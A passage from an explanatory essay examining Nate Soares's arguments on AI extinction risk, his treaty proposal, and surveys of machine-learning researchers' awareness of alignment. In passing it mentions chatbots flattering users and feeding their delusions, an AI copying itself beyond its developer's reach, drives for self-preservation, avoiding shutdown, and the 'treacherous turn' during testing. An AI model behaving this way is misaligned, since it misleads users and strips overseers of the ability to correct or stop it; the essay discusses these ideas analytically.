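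Soares finds it harder to account for the fact that chatbots are usually helpful. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, pointed out that each generation of OpenAI's models had behaved better than the last. Soares replied that two theories predict this equally well. Training may have made the models care about helping people, or given them strange drives that produce helpful behaviour in most of the situations they have met so far. If both theories give a 95% chance of a helpful answer, a helpful answer doesn't favour either theory. He therefore looks at the failures, such as chatbots that feed a user's delusions even though they can explain, when asked, that they should tell the person to get some sleep.

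The reply works for situations much like those in training. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations would favour the first theory, and some of the failures may be ordinary unreliability that better training will reduce. Soares also overstated how helpless the companies are. He said that when a version of ChatGPT flattered people too much, all OpenAI could do was "ask nicely" for it to stop, but OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to an earlier version. This crude repair worked, though it wouldn't work on a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

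At Google, Soares had wanted researchers to find ways to look inside a system and check its goals. When someone at Harvard asked about such research, he said it was progressing too slowly to keep up with AI.

He set out what he wanted instead in a conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. In the AI-generated transcript, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses AI developers who put the chance of disaster at about 25%. Soares says that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing, however useful it was. The comparison doesn't depend on his own estimate, which is much higher. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a late 2023 survey in which nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median 5% chance of human extinction, and a city would also close a bridge with a 5% chance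 of collapsing. However, no single country or company can stop AI everywhere the way a city can close its own bridge.

Soares proposes an international treaty under which governments would monitor the chips that companies use to train the most advanced systems. People could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and specialised medical AI, so a good part of Google's AI business would survive. Bateman objected that a freeze would leave America in front, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares answered that other countries could still catch up on existing technology, perhaps by using American chips remotely. The Americans could cut off that access, however.

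If a country broke the treaty, Soares would start with sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and go to war only as a last resort. He cites the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, while Soares is asking AI companies to give up what they were founded to build. He and Yudkowsky would close even Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence safely.

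Albergotti, a technology journalist who read the book with an open mind, complained that there was "no way to disprove it". He also relayed an anonymous physicist's objection that an AI can't perfect itself because its methods of correcting mistakes are also faulty. In the physicist's example, a system almost certain that the Earth is flat would just invent better conspiracy theories. This challenges Soares's claim in his Google lecture that a capable system has reason to correct its false beliefs. But a nearly certain system can still correct itself. If it starts 99.99% sure that the Earth is flat and sees three independent observations, each 100 times more likely if the Earth is round, its confidence drops to about 1%. The objection holds only if the system also misjudges the evidence. That is possible, but a system that generally misjudged evidence would be bad at most tasks.

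The contrast with the Google lecture is poor evidence that Soares tailored his message to his audience. He may have been gentler with programmers, but by the time of the book tour AI had also advanced enormously, and he had come to think that research would not be ready in time. A company talk from the same tour would be a much better comparison.

### What AI researchers had absorbed

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, more than seven years after Bostrom's visit to Google. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked what the researchers thought.

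About 76% of respondents had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They disagreed about whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing, though Bostrom had tried to explain with his "treacherous turn" why testing might not help. Others thought nobody would write an objective function that caused the problem, which was much the same answer Yann LeCun had given Russell. Many also assumed that someone else, such as a government or the leading companies, was dealing with it.

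Severin Field asked about familiarity more systematically. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. About two thirds were academics, and fewer than twenty people worked in industry. This table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | All respondents |
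|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimization, choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Scalable oversight, supervising AI whose work is hard for people to check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what people would want if they knew more | 77% |

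Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it, as the table implies.

People can know an idea without knowing its name. Many machine learning researchers practise empirical risk minimization every time they train a model, yet 43% barely recognised the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, an idea close to instrumental convergence. Only 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

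The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Field concludes that the first step should be to teach the basic concepts. That might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample also exaggerates the link between knowledge and worry, because most of its safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship and were bound to know the vocabulary.

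Awareness probably grew after ChatGPT, but Gates's 41% can't be reliably compared with the 67% of Field's respondents who knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The two studies asked different questions of different people, and someone who finds the subject interesting is more likely to answer an emailed survey about it.

In a much larger survey, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, writing for the team, reports that their answers told "a very different story" from headlines about the long-term threat to human existence. But the question covered only each researcher's greatest worry, so someone could answer "disinformation" and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

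### Why these studies can't measure the talks

None of these findings isolates the effect of company talks. The studies sampled people who write research papers, not the engineers, salespeople and lawyers who might attend a lunchtime talk at Google, and there is no comparable survey from before the talks began. By 2025, anyone in the field could also have learned the argument from books, colleagues, the news or ChatGPT.

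Asking employees whether they had attended wouldn't solve the problem. An office of 1,000 people might include 100 who already worry about AI. If 40% of them and 10% of the others go to a talk, the audience will consist of 40 worried people and 90 others. Even if the talk changes nobody's mind, 31% of those who attended will be worried afterwards, compared with 7% of those who stayed away.

A fair test would assign people at random. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including one by Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and recorded their opinions before and after reading. A company could randomly allocate places at an oversubscribed talk, though it would need many people. Field's 111 respondents formed groups of about 28, too small to detect anything but a large effect.

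Gates's interviews are the best evidence that a single conversation can have an effect. Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to take new action at work. But there was no comparison group, and participants may have given polite answers because the interviewer was contacting them again. An hour alone with someone who answers your particular objections is also very different from a talk in an auditorium with time for perhaps six questions.

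No first-hand statement has turned up from an engineer saying that a company talk on AI risk changed their views or work. The Google engineers who met Douglas Hofstadter in 2014 credited him with drawing them into AI, but through a book they had read when young. Soares, a former Google employee, made AI risk his career, but he told Bateman that he recognised the danger on Thanksgiving Day in 2012, almost two years before Bostrom spoke at Google.
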